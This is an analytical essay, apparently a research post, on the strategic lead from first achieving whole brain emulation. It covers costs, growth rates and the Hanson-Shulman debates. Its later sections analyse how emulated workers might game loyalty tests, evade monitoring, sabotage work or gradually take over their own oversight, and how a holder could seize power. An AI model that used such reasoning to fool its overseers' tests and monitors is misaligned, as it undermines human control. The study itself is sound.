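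The memo's figures show how much difference this could make. By its estimate, one emulation would need as much computing as 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour while thinking at up to about five times human speed. A company with a million such chips could run between 25 and 100 emulations, about as many as the staff of a small department. If the scan and the functional model take another 20 years, and the price of computing halves every two years in that time, the same money would run about a thousand times as many emulations. Each would cost $20 to $80 an hour, which is in the normal range of wages for skilled people, and the first project would start with 25,000 to 100,000 of them, a workforce the size of a large corporation's.

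The argument is sound about how much a lead is worth, but it leaves out how long the lead lasts. Expensive computing also keeps poorer rivals out. If one state can afford the first emulation and everybody else has a tenth of its budget, that state would be alone for more than six years by the calculation above. Early emulation could therefore mean a longer monopoly over something less useful. Whether that is safer depends on whether the holder can use a few dozen expensive emulations to gain a lasting advantage before the price falls.

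The overhang matters most if the computers are idle, or if the holder can easily outbid their current users. If advanced AI arrives first, those computers will already be doing cognitive work more cheaply than emulations could, so the holder would have little reason to switch them to running emulations.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start, though they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. If thousands of people have already been scanned when the functional model arrives, the first emulations could be a varied population with many owners, rather than a million copies of one loyal engineer. But this requires the functional model to come last, and computers would keep improving in the meantime, which conflicts with their other advice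 favouring slow computers. And if a single organisation owns all the stored scans, a larger starting population would only give that organisation more workers.

### Hanson and Shulman in 2008

The fullest argument about the size of the lead took place on a blog over a day or two in November 2008. In *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" is the debate's slang for an explosive burst of self-improvement), Hanson (2008) argues that the exclusive right to make an emulation that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Even so, he says, nobody could raise a trillion for a project with a 1% chance of success, because too many clever-sounding people make crazy claims. Once an attempt costs less than a billion, he expects dozens of groups to try. He expects most to fail within a decade, and the rest to learn from those failures what to avoid.

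Eventually one project succeeds, and money pours into the others. They would need a long time to copy the success only if their methods were very different, and Hanson couldn't imagine that many ways to emulate a brain. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first emulation also wouldn't settle who wins, because it would probably be too expensive to sell, and the team that made it might be slower than others at the thousands of small improvements that bring the cost down. Hanson cites the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart as a precedent. Engelbart rightly saw that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, but he could not turn this into success for his own team.

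Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on those dozens of groups. If projects finish at random dates within the same ten years, the average gap between the first and the second is about four months with thirty projects and two and a half years with three. Three contenders is a more realistic number than thirty if a human scan costs closer to $100 billion than to $4 billion. As Hanson says, news of the first success would bring in money and shorten the gap, but it would be shortening a gap of years rather than months.

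Shulman answered the same day, and he didn't need a longer lead than Hanson's. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* he starts from the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. From then on the project has no reason to hire outsiders or work with competitors, since it can copy its own best people, and only hardware limits its research. He calls the stock of knowledge s, the hardware h, and the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware supports e, which rises as knowledge grows. Knowledge then accumulates at the rate

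ds/dt = h × e(s).

In this equation, the speed of progress is proportional to hardware, so twelve times the hardware makes everything happen twelve times as fast. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's knowledge. If both had twelve times the hardware, knowledge would double every month, and a rival still six months behind would have less than 2%. If improvements get harder to find, so that e rises less than in proportion to s, each doubling takes longer than the one before and the leader's advantage shrinks. Nobody can measure e(s) without emulations, so the equation shows what the outcome depends on but can't predict it.

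Shulman thought a government could supply the hardware by handing over its country's server farms, which would allow many millions of copies immediately because each would cost less than a high-end salary. But a cost below a high-end salary doesn't mean that enough hardware is available. Five million copies at $100,000 a year each would use $500 billion worth of computing a year, so his scenario needs either a large hardware overhang or a country with very large data centres. He suggested that a private company could earn the money for hardware by selling music, games and books made by fast emulations, without ever letting the emulations' files leave the building. It might also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for server time.

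Hanson replied that Shulman was making a basic economic mistake. He argued that cheap emulations would make the leader rich, but other rich organisations could also invest in research. The leader would also give up rental income for every hour its own emulations spent on research. Miller agreed with Hanson, arguing that a rival could raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to make long-term profits. Shulman answered that the leader would lose its exclusive knowledge if it sold the technology, so keeping it in-house for a while would be more profitable. He also thought investors would lend only if they expected courts could enforce repayment afterwards.

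Hanson's point about opportunity cost fits this product badly, though it is correct for most products. The leader's emulated engineers know an unpublished design, which makes them worth more inside the project than any outsider would pay. A rival that borrows billions can still hire only human engineers, who work at human speed and have to discover the design for themselves. Money therefore helps a rival much less than Miller suggests, at least until the design becomes known outside the project.

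Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Shulman comes from their different starting points. Hanson starts when emulations are still too expensive to use, which is what happens if computing is the last technology to be ready. The leader has spent everything on one copy and can't do much with it in a year. Shulman starts when emulations are cheap and hardware is plentiful. If the functional model is the last piece to be ready, that could be true from the first day, and a year's lead might be more than enough.

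### Which ingredient looks last now?

Computing power probably won't decide the size of the lead. At the memo's prices, Sandberg's largest budget of $1 billion would pay for enough rented hardware to run one emulation continuously for one and a half to nearly six years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short visual companion to the survey, identifies the main barrier as experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. It compares twelve landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well but that their makers have done little to check them against behaviour. Computing could become a deciding factor if emulation requires models that treat each branch of a neuron separately, which need roughly a hundred times as much computing as the simplest kind, according to the memo. Nobody knows yet whether it does.

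The memo says it is unclear whether scanning or the functional model will be the bottleneck, though it calls the rules of learning the critical uncertainty. Scanning mostly needs money and engineering, whereas working out the rules needs discoveries that money may not produce on schedule. Recording from living brains has improved about a hundredfold in 25 years, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, and the best methods now capture up to millions of neurons at once in small animals. At that pace, it would take another 60 years or so to get from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain. Researchers may not need to record them all, since they could learn the rules from samples. They could also simulate synapses molecule by molecule, but with current algorithms each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical experiment.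 Very capable AI might reduce that cost, according to the memo.

The functional model looks like the hardest part. When someone solves it, there will probably be no human scans ready to run, because hardly anyone will pay $4 billion, let alone $100 billion, to scan a person before they know how to run the result. Projects will scan flies and mice first, and Schons thinks emulations of animals as simple as a fruit fly or a fish larva could arrive within years. Somebody will probably work out the model, show that it works on a mouse, and then scan a human. Everybody else would therefore have warning once an emulated mouse could learn, unless the project kept it secret.

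The memo's schedule for a world that already has advanced AI gives a rough estimate of the lead. Working out the functional model takes 3 to 12 months, testing it on mice takes 2 to 4, and scanning a human takes 2 to 4 more, mostly one after another. If a rival with equally good AI and enough microscopes starts from nothing on the day the leader announces its mouse, it has to repeat the first two stages and finishes 5 to 16 months behind. If the leader says nothing until it has a human emulation, the rival has to repeat all three and finishes 7 to 20 months behind. If the rules leak along with the news of the mouse, a rival with a plant ready could be a few months behind at most. Apart from the last case, these leads are close to Hanson's guess of about a year, though he imagined dozens of competing start-ups and no advanced AI.

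## What could the holder do before others caught up?

The memo's schedule implied a lead of 5 to 20 months. Such a lead could be worth anything from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on how fast the holder's resources double while it lasts. The evidence is economic theory, extrapolation from history and cost estimates. Older writing on emulation assumes cheap, fast copies and an economy that doubles every few weeks, but in the most detailed recent estimate, the holder would have a few dozen workers who cost more than almost any human and think only a little faster.

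### An economy that doubles every few weeks

Hanson made the case for very fast growth in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for skilled workers would affect the whole economy at once. He supposed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

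He gives three reasons why growth would speed up. Employers could make workers as they needed them instead of waiting two decades, which might by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls at that faster rate. A faster-growing economy also brings more money and more users to computing, which makes computers improve faster still.

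The same process drives wages down, as Shulman describes. Suppose a skilled emulation can earn $100 an hour and its computing rents for $20. Anyone with a copy can make another $80 an hour by starting a second one, so people start more. The extra workers push wages down and the extra demand for machines pushes rents up, until the two meet at, say, $30. A new copy then earns only enough to pay for its computing, and a human who needs $40 an hour to live on can't survive on wages. Hanson expected humans to live off investments instead, since the owners of land and machines would grow richer about as fast as the economy.

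But that outcome depends on competition. A sole holder owns every copy, so it has no reason to keep copying until its profit disappears. It would stop while wages were still well above the price of computing, and keep the difference. Shulman expects superorganisms to limit copying in the same way, to fund further research. As long as the holder is selling labour, exclusive control makes each copy more profitable and changes the wider economy less than competition would.

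Hanson bases his doubling times on history. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years once farming began, while world output now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold the first time and 60-fold the second. If the next jump is of similar size, he writes, the economy will double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). *The Age of Em*, his later work on a society of emulations, suggests a doubling every month.

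Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum essay, accepts that the trend exists but questions what justifies projecting it forward. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". It weighs several objections, including that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and that a few tasks nobody can automate might delay everything else. It also notes that growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented. That rate doubles output about every two and a half years, which is still about 45 times slower than doubling every three weeks.

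### What a lead multiplies

If the holder's resources double at a steady rate, its lead multiplies them by

growth factor = 2^(lead time / doubling time).

With a doubling time of three weeks, a six-month lead allows about 8.7 doublings, which is growth by a factor of about 400. With a doubling time of one year, the same lead allows half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. If a rival later follows the same path at the same speed, the holder stays ahead by that factor.

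| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 20 | 400 | 165,000 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 |

The doubling time matters much more than the length of the lead. A holder would do better with a three-month lead and a three-week doubling time than with a four-year lead and a one-year doubling time.

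The holder's final share of world output also depends on its starting share. If its output grows 400-fold while everyone else's stays flat, a country that starts with 20% ends up with 99%, and a company that starts with 0.1% ends up with about 29%. If its output doubled once a year, six months of growth would take the country from 20% to 26% and the company from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

There are two reasons to doubt that a holder could reach the top row, even if Hanson is right about the economy as a whole. First, he expected growth to speed up gradually. If the change resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would take about three years to go from the first visible departure from the trend to doubling annually, and would then grow perhaps a millionfold in two years. A one-year lead would end before the fast growth began. Second, he attributes most improvement to the many people who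 build and use a technology, and much less to research laboratories. A holder that keeps its emulations in one building therefore gives up much of what was supposed to make growth so fast.

### Twenty expensive workers

The LessWrong memo's central figure is 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. The memo also uses a forecast, published with the scenario *AI 2027*, of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. All of those chips together could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of the chips could run 20. Such forecasts count chips by how fast they calculate, but emulations mostly need memory, so the true number of emulations could be somewhat higher or lower.

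At the memo's top speed of about five times human, 20 emulations working ordinary hours with holidays would do 100 person-years of work in a calendar year. If they never rested, they would do about 440, because a full-time job takes up only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An operator might get close to this by restarting rested copies, if the emulations accept it. Their computing would cost $7 billion a year. The same money would hire about 17,500 senior professionals at the memo's rate of $200 an hour.

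This is far from what people imagined in 2008. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine being able to study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies. That much study would require a mind that runs about 110,000 times as fast as ours. At five times human speed it would take 20 years, and the million copies would need 500 times the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026.

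Memory accounts for the high price. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the simplest program updates each of them 10,000 times per simulated second. Nearly all of those updates are unnecessary, since a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. A better program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, working out in one step how it has changed since the last one. With that method and somewhat less precise numbers, about 5,000 H100s could do all the arithmetic. But the machine must still hold the state of every synapse, because a signal could reach any of them next. Those states fill between 1 and 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding them therefore takes 12,500 to 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds down to 10,000 to 40,000.

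Speed is limited for a different reason: the model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, and the neurons' calculations take about 11. At ten times, each step has 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations. At a hundred times, it has 1 microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the data centre's network and come back, so adding chips wouldn't help.

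### How far could the cost fall?

Hanson expected the first project to find shortcuts that would reduce the computation needed by several powers of ten, quickly at first and then with more difficulty. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could achieve reductions on that scale in a program they didn't understand. A program that updated every synapse at every step would need 400,000 to a million chips, so the memo's lower estimate already includes much of this reduction. Its central figure also assumes that the operator can remove many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has confirmed in simulations of this kind.

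Simpler neuron models would improve speed more than memory use. Once the program stops updating idle synapses, most of the remaining arithmetic goes into updating neurons, so simplifying them shortens each step. If that let the same 20,000 chips run at ten times human speed, an hour of thought would cost half as much.

Training a neural network to imitate the emulation could save far more. AI companies use this technique, called distillation, to train small models to imitate large ones. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, which is 300 to 1,000 times fewer than the emulation needs. If the cost fell in proportion, a distilled emulation would cost $40 to $130 an hour, and 1% of the world's AI computing could run 6,000 to 20,000 of them.

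According to the memo, a network could probably learn to predict a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less certain that the network could predict how their beliefs and memories would develop over years. To learn that, it might need recordings of an emulation that had lived through those years. At five times human speed, ten years of experience takes two calendar years, and running more copies in parallel doesn't shorten this. The holder's lead might well be over before the training data was complete.

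The cost could in principle fall much further. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s at full power draw about 14 megawatts, 700,000 times as much. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman considers what would happen if AI matched the brain's efficiency. The brain shows that enormous savings are physically possible, but the holder would have to invent and manufacture new hardware, which takes years rather than months.

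### Would any of this amount to domination?

Profit alone isn't a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defines this as advantages "sufficient to enable [an actor] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*). A company that earned trillions would fall short of this if its government could still take it over. Hanson thought that without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, a leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Shulman replied that a million copies of a few like-minded experts would form a more cohesive cartel than any in history.

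#### Research

Twenty emulations would make the most difference to research on emulation itself. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it today, so 20 emulations that never rested would come close to doubling the field's labour, and the holder could choose to copy only the best researchers. The emulations would look for ways to reduce the computing power each of them needs. If they cut it tenfold in six months, the same chips would run 200 emulations instead of 20.

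This is the feedback Shulman had in mind, but experiments slow it down. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature however fast the researchers think, so a six-month lead leaves time for two to six consecutive rounds of experiments. Another 440 person-years of work a year would matter much less in fields where large companies and states already employ tens of thousands of researchers.

#### Money

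At $40,000 an hour, one emulation costs $350 million a year to run, so the holder would lose money by hiring out its emulations for ordinary skilled work. A novelist who normally takes a year to write a book could write five in that time as an emulation, but each book would have to earn $70 million to pay for the computing.

Suppose instead that distillation works and the cost drops to $40 an hour. The holder runs 20,000 emulations at five times human speed and sells their time for $100 per hour of work. If they never rest, it makes a profit of about $80 billion a year. That would put it among the most profitable companies in the world, but the world economy was already producing about $50 trillion a year in 2008. Hanson also thought it might take months or years for regulators to give approval and for customers to reorganise their work around emulations. Much of the money would therefore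 arrive after the lead had ended.

#### Cyber operations

Hacking requires no factories, which makes it attractive to a holder with little time. For example, emulated hackers could sabotage a rival's scanning plant. If that delayed the rival by six months, a six-month lead would double, and the growth factor over the lead would be squared. With a doubling time of three weeks, the factor would rise from about 400 to about 165,000, but with a doubling time of one year, it would rise only from 1.4 to 2.

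The hackers could also try to steal computing power and run more emulations on it. This is hard when each emulation needs 20,000 chips that synchronise at every step. If an emulation ran on hijacked machines around the world, with a delay of 50 milliseconds per step, one second of thought would take more than eight minutes. The holder would instead have to take over a whole data centre without its owner noticing. Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about stolen computing therefore applies mainly to a later period, when emulations can each run on a few machines.

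I don't see how 20 emulations could get from sabotage to domination. They would add the equivalent of a few hundred full-time hackers, and the largest states already employ more than that. A victim that can't win online can still disconnect its most important systems or retaliate with missiles.

#### Weapons

In Shulman's 2008 scenario, a government runs a Manhattan Project for emulation and fills its server farms with loyal copies. Some control military robots and vehicles, others watch the population, and the rest do research. Within days they are rapidly building infrastructure, and then they extend their control to the rest of the planet. He accepted that until then, a foreign attack on this government would mean nuclear war, as it would today.

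In his 2010 paper, Shulman considers how a superorganism might think about such a war. In his example, two powers can each destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For ordinary people, this is a reason never to strike. Shulman suggests that a superorganism might regard the loss as routine, because it could start new copies as soon as it had built new hardware with the spoils of war.

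But the victor's recovery depends on how fast it can build new hardware. Growing back from 10% to full strength takes 3.3 doublings, which is ten weeks if hardware doubles every three weeks and more than three years if it doubles every year. In the slower case, any large country that had stayed out of the war would be far ahead of the victor.

### Factories set the pace

How useful these routes are depends largely on how fast the holder can build things. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe three stages of growth after AI can automate human labour. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally production shifts to nanotechnology. They think the supply of physical labour could eventually double in days. But they expect this growth to start later and be slower than growth in software, because robots take longer to build more robots than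 AI takes to make smarter AI.

In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Damon Binder estimates the speed of the middle stage. He uses the US government's tables of what every industry buys from every other to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if machines did all the work, and finds that physical output would double about once a year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. However, the calculation treats labour as free. Emulations that cost $8,000 per hour of thought are far from free, so the holder would need much cheaper ones, or advanced AI, to reach even a one-year doubling.

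Today's robot industry grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time at about three years, and finds that output can't rise far above the current trend until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, also limits humanoid production to about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times current output. Even if a holder's emulations designed a perfect robot soldier, the holder couldn't exceed that limit until the supply of reducers grew.

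For anything physical, the table's one-year row therefore looks much more realistic than the three-week row, though even the one-year row may overstate growth. A country that starts with a fifth of world output and has a year's lead would finish with a third. This would be a huge shift in power, but the country's rivals would still have their nuclear weapons.

Forethought's post asks whether the leading country in AI could get around this by growing its economy, without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if growth keeps accelerating, each doubling takes less time than the last, so a lead of the same number of months spans more and more doublings. Forethought concludes that the leader could eventually produce over 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

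A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. I think that last condition would be very hard to meet, because other states would see the country's share of the world economy climbing towards 99%, and early on they would still be strong enough to stop it.

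### If others have advanced AI

The analysis so far has assumed that emulation is the only substitute for human thought. If advanced AI comes first, as seems likely, emulations will compete with it very poorly. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model, or about 200 if future models need a hundred chips each. A rival with 1% of the world's AI computing would have between 4,000 and 50,000 AI workers, while the holder would have 20 emulations.

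The wage argument then works against the holder, because AI systems would be the ones to multiply until the price of their work fell to the price of computing. Suppose an AI needs ten chips for an hour to do an hour of skilled work. Competition would push the price of that work towards the rent for ten chip-hours. An emulation at five times human speed uses 4,000 chip-hours for each hour of thought, so its owner would earn back only 1/400 of its running cost. Cheaper chips wouldn't help the holder, since they would reduce the AI's running cost by the same proportion.

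The holder could also use AI, and probably would, given that AI may have built its emulations. But its power would then come from the AI, and anyone with similar AI would have the same power. Exclusive control of emulation would add only the ability to do things that require a human, or a particular human. For example, a scan of a foreign weapons designer would be valuable for what she knows, and it would hardly matter how slow or expensive the emulation was to run.

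The holder's prospects are best in a world that restricts AI but not emulation, because its emulations would not have to compete with cheaper AI. Even then, by the memo's figures, an hour of their thought would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper to match a senior professional's hourly pay, and the holder would still need time to build factories after that.

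## Would the emulations stay loyal to their owner?

A head start is of little use unless the emulations do the work their owner wants. They would be copies of people, with aims of their own, and they would soon know more about the project than most of its human staff. Shulman argued in 2010 that an operator could produce any number of copies with the same fixed loyalties. Hanson replied in October 2011 that the drawbacks of such loyalty might outweigh its benefits, and that ordinary contracts could provide most of the same benefits. Both reason from economics, psychology and history.

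### Choosing a volunteer

Shulman's method starts with someone who will accept the deletion of individual copies of themselves as long as others survive. He expects to find such people because many who have thought about the question agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters is psychological continuity rather than personal identity. Someone with this view might regard the deletion of a copy made last night as no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Other volunteers might see deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier may be ready to die for her country.

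Shulman's evidence is a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Opinions about a thought experiment are weak evidence of how anyone would behave with an hour to live. Shulman also notes that the question covers only a person's successors, not copies that run side by side. But the holder needs only one suitable volunteer, and a scan that destroys the brain should deter most people who think a copy would be somebody else.

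Shulman points out that even a selfish volunteer has reason to want further training in loyalty. Suppose she expects to become two copies and cares about both equally. Each copy would favour itself, so she gets more of what she wants if the operator trains them to care about each other.

The economist Bryan Caplan expects owners to select for docility, since they choose which brains to copy. In the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies that docile people tend to be more neurotic, and that neurotic people are less productive. The owner also needs someone who can do original neuroscience as well as take orders, which leaves fewer candidates.

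### Testing the copies

The operator next puts copies through psychological tests and staged situations while watching their software run. Shulman gives no numbers, but we can estimate how much testing this might take. If a copy would betray the holder in a fraction p of tempting situations, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so if the copy passes all n tests, the operator can be 95% confident that its betrayal rate is below about 3/n.

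A holder with 20 emulations, each thinking at five times human speed without rest, would get about 876,000 hours of work a year from them. If one hour in a hundred offers a real chance of betrayal, the holder needs about 26,000 tests without a betrayal before it can expect less than one betrayal a year. The 20 emulations could complete that many hour-long tests in 11 days. At the LessWrong memo's price of $8,000 per hour of thought, the tests would cost about $210 million, which the holder could afford.

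Making the tests realistic is much harder. An emulated neuroscientist may notice that her experimental results are fake, because convincing fakes would require the knowledge that the holder wants her to discover. An emulation that recognises a test has a strong reason to pass it, even if it is disloyal. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) compares such an emulation to a prisoner, who can follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims.

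In *The Age of Em*, Hanson turns this uncertainty to the operator's advantage. He expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality. When something unusual happens, they suspect a test and behave especially well. This deterrent works only if they have something to lose. Let q be an emulation's estimate of the chance that an opportunity is real, G its gain from betrayal if it is, and L its loss if it is a test. It does better by betraying the holder if

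qG > (1 − q)L.

A copy that expects to be deleted within the hour has almost nothing of its own to lose, so L is close to zero unless it cares about the other copies. The operator can threaten to discard the saved state, and with it every future copy, but that threat works only on the kind of volunteer Shulman describes.

Monitoring the software may not do much to keep emulations loyal. *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that a large mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, so finding and removing disloyal ones could be difficult. This objection is especially strong for emulations, since their builders will probably have copied brains without understanding how they are organised. The operator could see every neuron fire and still not know what the emulated person thinks of her employer. Hanson expects emulations to read the surface of each other's minds by setting matching brain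 areas to matching states. That might expose a lie as it is told, but probably not a resentment that the emulation isn't thinking about at the time.

### Restarting before values drift

Once an emulation has passed its loyalty tests, the operator saves its state, starts copies from it for each job, and deletes the copies before experience can change their loyalties.

The same practice also raises output. Always working from a person's best moment brings a one-time gain. Hanson, who later came to a similar view, calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most work, at a half to a third of the usual cost. Selecting the best-trained copies brings gains that accumulate, because each round starts from the copies selected in the last. The operator could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation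 impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. A method that works on only one person's brain gives that person's superorganism an advantage that others can't imitate.

These experiments would be slow. At the memo's prices, putting a thousand copies through a month of full-time study, at 160 hours each, would cost $1.3 billion and occupy all 20 emulations for 67 days. A holder with a six-month lead could complete two rounds but would have little time for anything else.

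Hanson's main objection is that innovation suffers when copies never live long enough to adapt to their tasks. Shulman's partial answer is to let a copy study the job, save it again, and start the short-lived copies from the new state. But a copy that studies for a month could also change its mind about the holder in that time, so the operator must test it again. Copies that specialise in different fields also become different people, and Hanson doubts that there would be an easy way to merge them. Ten specialists would therefore need ten trusted states, and if each required the full 26,000 tests, testing alone would take 110 days. The holder could run fewer tests after each update, but it would then know less about the specialists than about its other workers, even though it relies on the specialists most.

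### Competition and contracts

Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market. Once copying has pushed wages down to the cost of computing, emulations have no money to spare. If the computing for an hour's thought rents for $30 and a superorganism gets twice as much done in that hour, it can pay up to $60. Emulations that refuse deletion can't match that, so they lose their hardware. A superorganism's members can also agree to limit their own copying, while an ordinary developer would need patents and courts to limit it. Shulman argues that countries face the same pressure, since a government that bans these practices might fall behind one that allows them.

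*Shulman On Superorgs* counters that property, contracts and trade already provide most of these gains. Farmers, for example, have long been efficient without shared values because they would starve if their land didn't produce enough. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay to run. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by others, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would cost little.

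Neither argument fits a sole holder very well. It has no competitors, so it would have to turn its workers into a superorganism deliberately, without market pressure to do it. But contracts are also a poor substitute inside a secret project, because the emulations can't go to court. A worker who restarts every morning from the same saved state also can't remember whether the holder kept yesterday's promises, and the holder controls any records it might show the worker.

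A monopoly also removes a safeguard Hanson relies on. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that an emulation costs $10 a year to create and could earn $100. Many people would then be tempted to run hidden copies and force them to work. He would let wages fall until slavery is hardly worth the trouble. A monopolist would keep wages well above the cost of an emulation, because its profit comes from the difference.

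### From a team to a government

The last step in Shulman's method is to fill every post in an army, police force and bureaucracy with copies of an emulation in one trusted state. Each of the other residents might have a copy watching them. He thinks the copies could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a tyranny.

Hanson thinks experience suggests the opposite. A single brain has more unified values than a family, and a firm has more unified values than a nation, even though large groups would gain a great deal from unity. In *Contingent Superorganism*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2011) likewise observes that people can serve a group almost as ants do, but only temporarily and under special conditions such as war or sport.

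This history is about groups of different people, so it is only a loose guide to copies of one person. A 2011 review, *The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality*, lists features that make human groups resemble beehives, including little inherited variation and a common fate. Copies from one saved state have no inherited variation, so they resemble a beehive more than any human group does in that respect. But they may have less of a common fate, since a copy that disappears after an hour doesn't share the fate of one that the operator keeps.

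By the time he wrote *The Age of Em*, Hanson had accepted much of the mechanism. He expects copies of the same person to trust each other more than identical twins do, and he thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible because they could put spurs (short-lived copies) in positions of trust. He still expects many rival families of copies, and he warns that each would favour its own members.

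Hanson's objection about scale wouldn't apply to the first holder in the early months. All the AI chips in the world could run only enough emulations to watch the residents of a large village one-to-one. Twenty copies would form a team, and Hanson agrees that humans are well adapted to loyal teams. His objection would become important only if emulations got cheap enough for the holder to run a country with them.

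### The same flaw in every copy

Copying changes how disloyalty is distributed, even if it doesn't change the average. Suppose 20 human employees each have an independent 1% chance of being secretly disloyal. There is an 18% chance that at least one of them is, and practically no chance that most of them are. If the holder instead has 20 copies of one saved state, with a 1% chance that it contains a hidden grievance, there is a 99% chance that all 20 are loyal and a 1% chance that none are.

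The expected number of traitors is the same whether the emulations are copies of one volunteer or of different people. Copies of one volunteer are much safer if the holder mainly fears a leak, which takes only one person, but more dangerous if it fears a takeover. Human conspirators have to find each other, while each copy can guess what the others would do by asking what it would do itself. For example, if the holder lied to the volunteer about her family and one copy discovers this, any other copy that sees the same evidence will probably react the same way.

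A shared weakness is as serious as a shared grievance, because an argument or trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. An outsider who has stolen the saved state can practise on it until one works. The holder could reduce both risks by using several volunteers from different backgrounds and having their emulations watch each other, much as Shulman proposes for treaty inspections. But it would then have to test several states instead of one, and it would face the favouritism that Hanson predicts.

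### Bargaining with the managers

An emulation has almost no bargaining power if its owner can restart it from a saved state. Suppose one of Calder's emulations refuses to work until the company promises never to delete it. Calder can end that copy and start another from the morning's saved state. If the new copy makes the same demand, Calder can reword the task and try again as often as it likes, since no copy remembers the earlier attempts.

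The emulation gains power as it learns. If it has worked on a problem for a month, Calder loses that work by restarting it. If it alone understands why the new neuron model works, it can hide a result or plant a fault, and the managers may not notice. Calder must therefore choose between copies that are easy to control and copies that learn enough to be really useful.

Caplan sees little danger of organised rebellion. An owner could create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and then threaten any later copy with pain if it achieved less. This might work for jobs that somebody has done before. But nobody knows how long it should take to discover the rules of learning, so a manager can't tell whether a researcher is stuck or stalling.

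Hanson's review of the literature supports this distinction. Overcoming Bias lists rowing galleys and picking cotton as typical jobs for workers under complete control. Slaves who did complex work, or who could easily sabotage it, more often controlled the details of their jobs and kept some of the income. One reader of Econlib (2016) had employed a prisoner on work release who couldn't risk disagreeing with him, because any complaint might have sent the prisoner back to jail. The man was more productive when he later worked there freely. This is a single anecdote, and the history is disputed. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of Hanson's statements simply wrong. But the point about complex work doesn't depend on those details, because it follows from how little of that work a manager can check.

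Calder's managers could also lose control without any revolt. They think at a fifth of the emulations' speed, so they will be tempted to let the emulations handle the schedules, then the progress reports, and eventually the loyalty tests. The emulations that mark those tests would help choose the next saved state. If they slightly favour candidates who share their opinion of the managers, the saved state's loyalties will shift, and restarting from it will no longer restore the original ones. Calder could use its oldest trusted state to mark the tests, but that state would know the least about current work.

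### Damaged copies and sealed channels

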